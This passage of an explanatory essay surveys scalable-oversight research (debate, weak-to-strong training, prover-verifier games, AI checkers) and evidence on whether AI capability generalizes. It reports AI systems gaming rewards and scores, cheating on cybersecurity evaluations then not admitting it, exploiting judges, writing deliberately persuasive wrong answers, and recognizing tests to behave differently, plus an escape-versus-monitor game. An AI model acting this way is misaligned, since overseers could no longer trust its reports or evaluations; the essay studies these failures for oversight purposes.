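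The theorem also requires a precisely defined question. "Different" has an exact definition for networks, so the judge can make up a new puzzle whose answer she knows and the machine doesn't. Nobody has an exact definition of a good merger, and the judge can't make such a puzzle by shuffling one.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for less precise questions. Two AI systems take opposite sides and make short statements in turn, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

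Suppose one copy of Claude argues for the merger and another argues against it. The first copy says merging would save $40 million a year. When the opponent disputes this, the first copy splits the figure into $25 million from closing duplicate warehouses and $15 million from sharing software. The opponent disputes the warehouse savings, then the savings from one warehouse, and finally quotes that warehouse's lease, which runs until 2034 and can't be ended early. The judge has to read only that lease. She hasn't checked the $40 million, but if the opponent attacked the weakest point it could find, she has learned a good deal about the rest.

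A judge with modest computing power who reads one machine's answer can settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof, such as the pair of factors that multiply to a given number. The theorem behind the proposal is that the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters who both play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) extended the theory to debaters with limited computing power and showed that, under its rules, the debater arguing for the correct answer can still expect to do better.

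Irving and colleagues also tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, which the debaters took turns choosing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the debaters could not misrepresent a pixel, whereas debaters arguing about a merger could make false statements.

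Debate works only if it is easier to catch a debater who lies than to discredit one who tells the truth. One known problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a debater splits a claim into many parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can work out which one.

Suppose a debater claims that 2,027,651,281, the number from the start of this reference, is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor no larger than its square root, about 45,029. The debater splits the claim into 46 parts: no factor between 2 and 1,000, none between 1,001 and 2,000, and so on. Only the part covering 44,001 to 45,000 is false, because 44,021 is a factor. With a number hundreds of digits long, there could be too many parts for anyone to search. The opponent might know that the claim is false, since quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but still be unable to point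 to the false part. For this question the opponent could just show the judge the quick test, but most questions don't have one.

If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw, she will accept false ones, but if she rejects them all, she will also reject long arguments that are correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the false part of a claim. One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but the other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is true. Suppose one of 46 parts is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can then give every part a probability of 45/46, or about 98%. This is only slightly off for each true part, and the prover can't gain by challenging any single estimate, because it doesn't know which part is false either.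 Together, the estimates imply that one part is expected to be false, which is enough to reject a claim that needs all 46 to be true.

However, the estimator could give the same 98% to the parts of a true claim and cause that claim to be rejected too. The protocol's guarantee therefore depends on stability: the honest side must have an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the estimates. A case for a merger that rests on several separate benefits may be stable, but a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is not, and people often need the most help with arguments of that kind.

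### Debate in practice

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but when everyone had the same information, it didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. The merger is closer to the second case, because the company already has its own leases and wants the machine's judgment about them.

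Carro and colleagues picked ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. They wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over them. Each copy got three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

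After a debate, the share of judges who correctly chose between two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that had to argue for one answer, right or wrong. This did not help them, and their share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best result came from combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A board with that accuracy would still be wrong about a third of the time and would want more evidence.

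The researchers also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. These judges chose correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing, so it isn't clear that a debate teaches people anything beyond the point in dispute.

Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Three quarters of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

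Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Weak judges may do better when there is less conflict between the advisers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which the two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge gained 6.3 points on average, while stronger judges lost about three.

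Developers could also use debate to train models by rewarding whichever side the judge prefers. Carro and colleagues describe two such experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker judge made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The other experiment reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

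### What happens as the gap grows

All these judges faced debaters only somewhat more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in capability widens. Language models played four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. In debate, the overseer was the judge. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret killer. In the third game, one model hid a harmful function in a short program and another inspected the code. In the fourth, one model played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another played the company's monitor.

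"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses the Elo scale from chess to rate each model's general ability and its skill on each side of four games. When the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability, the paper calculates that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. A chess player that far behind scores about 9%, so the overseer would do little better than that in three of the four games. The calculated rates fall further for stronger systems.

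These figures already account for a strategy in which people use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. A slightly stronger model is easier to check than a much stronger one, but every stage has to work. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

Debate did best because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them. In the code game, greater capability helped the model hiding the function more than the model looking for it, but the researchers traced this to more capable models writing more functions that worked, not disguising them better. These results come from 2025 models playing simple games, so they don't establish how much each side gains from greater capability in today's systems. They do show that the gains differ a great deal from task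 to task, so a company can't apply a result from debate to another way of checking.

### Weak teachers, strong students

Another approach is to train the stronger machine on the weaker judge's answers and hope that it learns more than the judge knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model as the judge. They trained the small model on a task, had it answer new questions, and trained a much larger model on those answers, including the mistakes. They then compared the larger model's performance with that of the same large model trained on the correct answers.

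The researchers measure the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one would be right 90% of the time if trained on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's answers, it has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap after learning from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was four years older. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the smaller model's.

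The method assumes that the large model has already learned a lot and the weak teacher only has to point it at the task. It worked badly for the task closest to judging advice, which was predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The analogy with people supervising a superhuman machine is also imperfect. GPT-4 had learned from text written by humans, who are far better at these tasks than GPT-2, so its training text in a sense already contained the right answers. No text by a superhuman author exists for a future machine to learn from.

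In April 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to nine Claude agents (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). Two human researchers had first spent seven days on established methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. The agents worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which they had worked on. It gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model.

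In that experiment, unlike in the merger, a server scored each idea an agent submitted by comparing its results with the correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call such problems outcome-gradable and acknowledge that most research on making AI safe isn't like that. They hope that a general solution found on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them. But nobody could measure whether it had carried over to those problems, and people discovered the method's failure on Sonnet 4 only because they could measure it there.

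The agents also tried to game the score. In the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and had the strong model pick it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic warns that as models improve, their methods may become too strange for people to follow, which it calls "alien science".

### Answers made for checking

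Developers can also train a machine to give answers that a weaker reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its written solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" describes a training game modeled on interactive proofs. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model was rewarded for writing solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In its helpful role the solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role they had to be wrong. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training did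 not use their reactions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky ones.

The helpful writer gained only about half as much accuracy from training as a model trained for correctness alone. A clearer but less accurate machine can still be more useful. Suppose an obscure machine is right 90% of the time and a clear one 80%, and that readers can't tell the obscure machine's mistakes from its correct answers. If they spot three quarters of the clear machine's mistakes and never reject a correct answer, 94% of the answers they accept from it will be right.

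This training also needs known answers, since someone has to tell the verifier which solutions were wrong. A model that learns to write clearly about mathematics could plausibly also write clearer business advice, but the experiment didn't test that. The same training made the sneaky writer's solutions more persuasive to people, which is a reason for caution.

### When the checker is another AI

People don't have time to read everything machines write, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. A second checker is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors.

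Two studies from 2025 suggest that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them less reliable as checks on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

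The likely reason is that companies train their models with much the same text and methods. The imaginary network for map configurations raised the same doubt, and researchers who use models as graders have to allow for it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cautions that an AI rater may fail in the same ways as the AI judges under study, so the rater's agreement with a human doesn't show that it is independent of those judges.

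Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of seven different judges, drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be chance. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer switched 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of three, lone judges with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than those with the right answer.

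Independently written checkers passed the Riemann proof, but programs by different authors can still share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently from one specification and ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Proof checkers are safer than those programs mainly because they all implement a short, exact list of logical rules. Nobody can write such a list for merger advice, so nobody can write an independent checker for it.

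Asking the machine about its own work is an even weaker check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five broke the rules in some runs. When testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI considers such behavior especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, for example in AI safety research. It found that more capable models did not cheat more often, and attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them.

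### A machine that can model its judge

The map program of 1976 contained no information about Appel, Haken or anyone else who would read its output, so it could make errors but couldn't tailor them to its readers. A language model learns from text that people wrote to explain, sell, flatter and reassure, and developers then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. It can therefore predict quite well what a particular reader will find convincing, and it can use that ability to support a false conclusion as easily as a true one.

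This can happen without any intention to deceive. If board members like a confident tone and a familiar business story, training on their approval will produce more of both, whether or not the advice gets better. This is the best argument for the breadth view so far, because here the machine's other abilities affect the value of the check. Knowing the judge helps the machine in a debate, whereas in the network test it could know everything else about the judge and still fail, since only knowing the result of the coin flip would help.

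Testers of a general system also can't assume that it will behave the same way outside a test, because it may recognize when it is being tested. Appel and Haken could try their program on Birkhoff's diamond and trust that it would treat the next configuration the same way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of rounds whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers with less to read.

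Honesty tests could become nearly worthless if an untrustworthy machine can recognize them. Suppose a trustworthy machine passes 99% of honesty tests, and an untrustworthy one that can't recognize tests passes half. Ten passes in a row then multiply the odds that the tested machine is trustworthy by more than 900. Now suppose the untrustworthy machine recognizes 96% of tests and always behaves well in those, but still passes only half of the rest. It passes 98% overall, so the same ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

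That is the worst case, and nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 is in it. A model can consider whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and a model that does conclude this may behave no differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a more direct measurement in Anthropic's report on the model. Investigators examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts they audited, up from 32–36% for earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

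Models that suspect they are being tested can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how someone might be testing them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect them to behave better in tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them even though it underestimated how often they respected warnings.

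Bad behavior in a test is worth taking seriously even when the model excuses it by reasoning that the situation is only a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating such behavior as important evidence. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was acting against weren't real. People want evidence of good behavior before they take a machine's advice, but unfortunately that evidence loses value when the machine suspects a test.

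### Narrow systems fool judges too

Defenders of the continuity view can reply that a machine doesn't need a concept of a judge to exploit one. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, which was all it could do. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It kept crashing and never finished the race, yet scored on average 20% higher than human players.

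A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind fooled themselves with an even simpler system. They trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people watch short clips and choose the better attempt. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The program had no representation of a person or a camera, but trial and error led it to a position that people rated highly.

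The reply is right that people should distrust a flawed measure whatever kind of machine they are measuring. KataGo's attacker, which knew nothing but Go, is another example. But a machine's breadth affects how such failures arise and how easily people can fix them. The robot hand needed many rounds of human ratings to find its trick, while a language model applies what it has learned about readers to a company board it has never encountered. Anyone could have exposed the hand's trick by looking from the side, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. A board reading merger advice can sometimes check it independently, by reading a lease or asking a rival adviser, but only where the advice rests on facts the board can get elsewhere.

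## Does more compute turn superiority in one domain into superiority in all?

More compute makes a machine better at whatever its developers train it to do, but how far the improvement spreads beyond that is much less clear. With a thousand times the compute, the boat-racing program would probably have circled its lagoon more efficiently. It would not have learned to read a lease, because its training rewarded only points in one game. More compute has made language models better at law, programming and mathematics at once, but their training covers all three.

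### One game

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex to measure how playing strength depends on compute, because the rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero's method of self-play. He then ran about 700 million games between saved versions of the networks and rated them on the Elo scale.

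Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, enough to beat the weaker version in about 95% of games. A Hex program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that the odds would be the same if each player drew one random number for every unit of compute and the highest number won. He suggests that a program may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but says the match could be a coincidence.

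Developers can also trade training for search during play. A program with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search at each move to play equally well. Jones explains that search during a game has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet.

The gains stop at perfect play, which a network reached on the 9×9 board after just under three hours on one graphics card. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that rate continued up to 19×19, the same card would need more than 90,000 years. So even within one game, the amount of compute that makes a program unbeatable on one board may be too little for it to play well on a larger one.

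Jones saw no sudden jumps in ability as compute grew, and results on small boards accurately predicted results on bigger ones. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularity in Connect Four and Pentago. They warn that their formula may not hold for the much larger games of Go, chess and shogi.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists the years in which computers caught up with the best human players: backgammon in 1979, chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and StarCraft in 2019. Each game took a new program, which could play only that game. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, but it needed a separately trained network for each.

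### Many tasks at once

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Jones recounts that researchers had studied how performance depends on a model's size since at least the 1980s, but the idea caught on after Joel Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that a language model's error falls by a power law as its training data grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues extended the law to compute. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage, so each further cut of that percentage takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

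These scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody can tell from them which skills it will gain. But text includes contracts, proofs, recipes and records of chess games, so a model that gets better at predicting all of it has usually learned something about each.

Cunningham gives several reasons why a model trained to imitate human writing can exceed human ability. People give different answers to the same question, so a model that has learned the typical answer avoids individual lapses. People also tend to write about what they know, so the model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. It can also combine observations from people who never met. Cunningham thinks these advantages let a model easily outdo any one person on average, since nobody is an expert in everything. It is much harder to beat the best human answer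 to each question, and in 2023 he found little evidence that any language model did.

Since then developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. It rewards them even if no person could have made them, so human ability is no longer the limit. However, the training needs a way to score a huge number of attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

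### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by measuring their time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and work out the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The 27 hours is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes.

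Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The pace had not slowed by November.

The estimates for long tasks are rough. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to verify, unlike much of the work people do.

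METR has begun testing models on work that is hard to score. Newsroom America describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures don't show that progress there has stopped.

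Records of real work also give shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks the company's AI agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore had a time horizon of only a few hours in October, when METR's measure was already above a day.

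Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks and badly overstate what AI can do in messy ones. He also thinks the gap between the two is growing. But OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of real tasks they could manage more than doubled in seven months. Naam makes a good case that the benchmark exaggerates ability, but his evidence doesn't show that performance on real work has stopped improving.

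Progress also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training run, 35% at launching one and 25% at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. All three are part of AI research, so even "better than people at AI research" is too broad a claim to help someone judge a particular result.

### Do abilities rise together?

Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. The index rewards breadth, so a highly specialized model can score low however good it is in its own field.

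Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as temperature scales do. A rise from 150 to 160 on a capability scale may not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. Hex ratings are clearer, because a 500-point lead always predicts the same share of wins. People can therefore say fairly exactly how much ten times the compute improves play in Hex, but not how much it improves general capability.

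An index like Epoch's makes sense only if abilities rise together. To test this, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.73. For two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks from different categories it was 0.68. (Epoch's notes on its method swap the last two figures, probably by mistake.)

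That is weaker evidence than it looks that a model that improves in one field improves in the others, because the models' release dates inflate the correlation. Suppose three models come from each of 2019, 2022 and 2025, and every model from a later year beats every model from an earlier year on both of two tests. Within each year, however, the best model on one test is the worst on the other. The correlation between the tests is then −1 within each year but 0.80 across all nine models.

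Epoch acknowledges the problem. Its comparison includes models as far apart as GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. The correlations show that the whole field has advanced on many fronts, but they are weaker evidence that a current model that leads in programming will also be good at advising on a merger.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same kind of data. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. One sum, with positive weights on every important benchmark, accounts for about half the variation. A second sum accounts for much less, and separates models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics.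 The five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude.

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant pattern. A single underlying ability may govern performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes Claude's unusual profile as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

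A year later, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have trained its models much more on mathematics in the meantime, or their general ability may have risen enough to improve their mathematics too. The difference matters a lot to the company considering a merger, because Claude's proofs are some evidence about its business advice if one general ability underlies both, but almost none if developers have to train each ability separately.

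Psychologists have argued about the same question for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed general intelligence as the explanation. A single factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models specialized in long reasoning.

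If that fall is real, models are becoming less alike in their relative strengths, even as they improve overall. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and even random scores would show a large common factor in a sample that small. Krakauer calls his results provisional and gives the same warning about release dates as Epoch. His more lasting point is that a common factor may only summarize the scores. It could arise from a single mechanism that the models share, or simply because later models are better at everything.

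A single scale also hides how people compare with models on each skill. An August 2026 extension of Epoch's index rates models and groups of people on four skills. On scientific knowledge, the best models were above every human group, including committees of experts. On long computer tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. The fourth skill covers older question-answering tests, which nobody had run on the newest models.

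These rankings are uncertain, because most models and people have taken only a few of the tests, and four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently. The lead in science is also partly due to recall. On one chemistry test the best model scored 81% and people with doctorates in the subject scored 43%, but knowing more facts than a chemist doesn't make a machine better at doing chemistry. The ranking on puzzles may already be out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model from November, scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the main tests of that skill, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

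### Specialists against generalists

If more compute extends a machine's ability to many fields, specialized systems should gradually lose their advantage. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest with six very hard problems, gives a fairly good comparison. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four problems. In 2025, the company's general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, solved five, according to the Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo.

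AlphaProof had trained on about 80 million mathematical statements in Lean. While working on a problem, it made up millions of similar ones to practice on. Eom Sang-il, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove everything in code. If Lean's library lacked a theorem, AlphaProof had to prove it from scratch, while Deep Think could cite it as a mathematician would.

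The problems were different each year and the general system had the benefit of another year of progress, so the contests don't prove that generality itself was the advantage. They do show that a general system can catch up with a specialist without losing its other abilities. AlphaProof, the specialist, solved fewer problems, but its answers were easier to trust because they came with proofs that Lean could check, whereas people had to read and grade Deep Think's.

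Specialized programs still play chess better than general ones, and anyone who wants the best move would choose Stockfish over a language model. A general system that can run other programs can play as well as Stockfish by using it, but the skill is then Stockfish's, and the evidence for that skill is Stockfish's track record.

Robot control is somewhere in between. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That month, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model designed for robots, ran a real humanoid that picked and packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. The tasks were too different for the percentages to measure the gap between the models, but a model trained mainly on text can now control a simulated humanoid.

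### Easy questions

A model with a high average score can still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

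Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five recent models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, but it is a good measure of how much the failures vary from one attempt to the next. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in a similar one, but models often can't.

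Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning at run time helped far less with perception than with questions about text or symbols. In Hex, Jones could trade training for run-time reasoning at a steady rate. Extra reasoning doesn't make up for poor vision so easily in these models, probably because a model that has misread a picture reasons for longer about the wrong scene.

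Models can also be uneven at tasks that people consider ordinary. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. He thinks it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. This is one reviewer's impression and is hard to measure, but someone asking the model for advice would need to know about this weakness, and a high score on a capability index would not reveal it.

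### Riemann as a test case

Many people expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain beyond AI's reach for much longer. In March 2026 Tao said that a proof would probably take a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October he said on a podcast that AI still couldn't tackle the problem, and he guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge released his proof five weeks later. According to Understanding AI, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The hypothesis is one of these problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Bettors on prediction markets also thought a proof unlikely.

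The superforecasters weren't necessarily wrong, since events with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. Tao's error is more informative because he knows the mathematics as well as almost anyone and has worked closely with AI systems, and he was still wrong by more than twenty years. Experts can judge how hard a problem is for people, but that evidently doesn't tell them how hard it is for a machine.

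One explanation is that the machine drew on more fields than a human expert does. Mathematicians, including Tao, have said this about AI proofs in general, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure it in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He compared the Riemann proof with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three proofs that people had found, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics and assigned each file of the five proofs, all written in Lean, to a field. He calculated the effective number of fields in each proof, which is 1 if every step lies in one field and N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields. The Riemann proof had the highest number, 12, and the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%.

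Zador compares Claude's approach with Deep Blue's. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching the tree of possible moves far more deeply than a person could, and Zador sees finding a proof as a search through a tree of possible arguments. The search in mathematics has to be wide as well as deep, and he thinks only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search all fields at once. On his account, breadth helped produce the result.

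The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't quite fit, because Deep Blue never had to choose which games to search and needed no knowledge of anything but chess. An AI that decides which of 35 fields might help with a problem is doing something closer to what Hanson's polymath does. Zador also warns that he is not a mathematician and that his analysis is automatic, so it may assign a file to the wrong field. The proof's 17 million lines also include a lot of background that may have little to do with its main idea. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. A map of that version would better show how many fields the argument needs.

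But all twelve of those fields are in mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalize far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The same model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. OpenAI's uneven results on research tasks and METR's results on judgment fit this view. Developers' training methods fit it too, because they rely on work that a computer can mark, which includes proofs but not wedding plans.

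### What could slow scaling down

Money is the most obvious limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which includes a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending on hardware. Over ten years, that rise would multiply spending by about 9,500. A company that spent $10 billion in the first year would be spending $95 trillion by the end, nearly as much as the whole world now produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow well before then. By the same estimates, cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year, so progress could continue more slowly even on a flat budget.

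Using the models costs money too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median use comes to $600,000 a year. Companies will pay this for research that might bring in billions, but for many other tasks a person would be cheaper.

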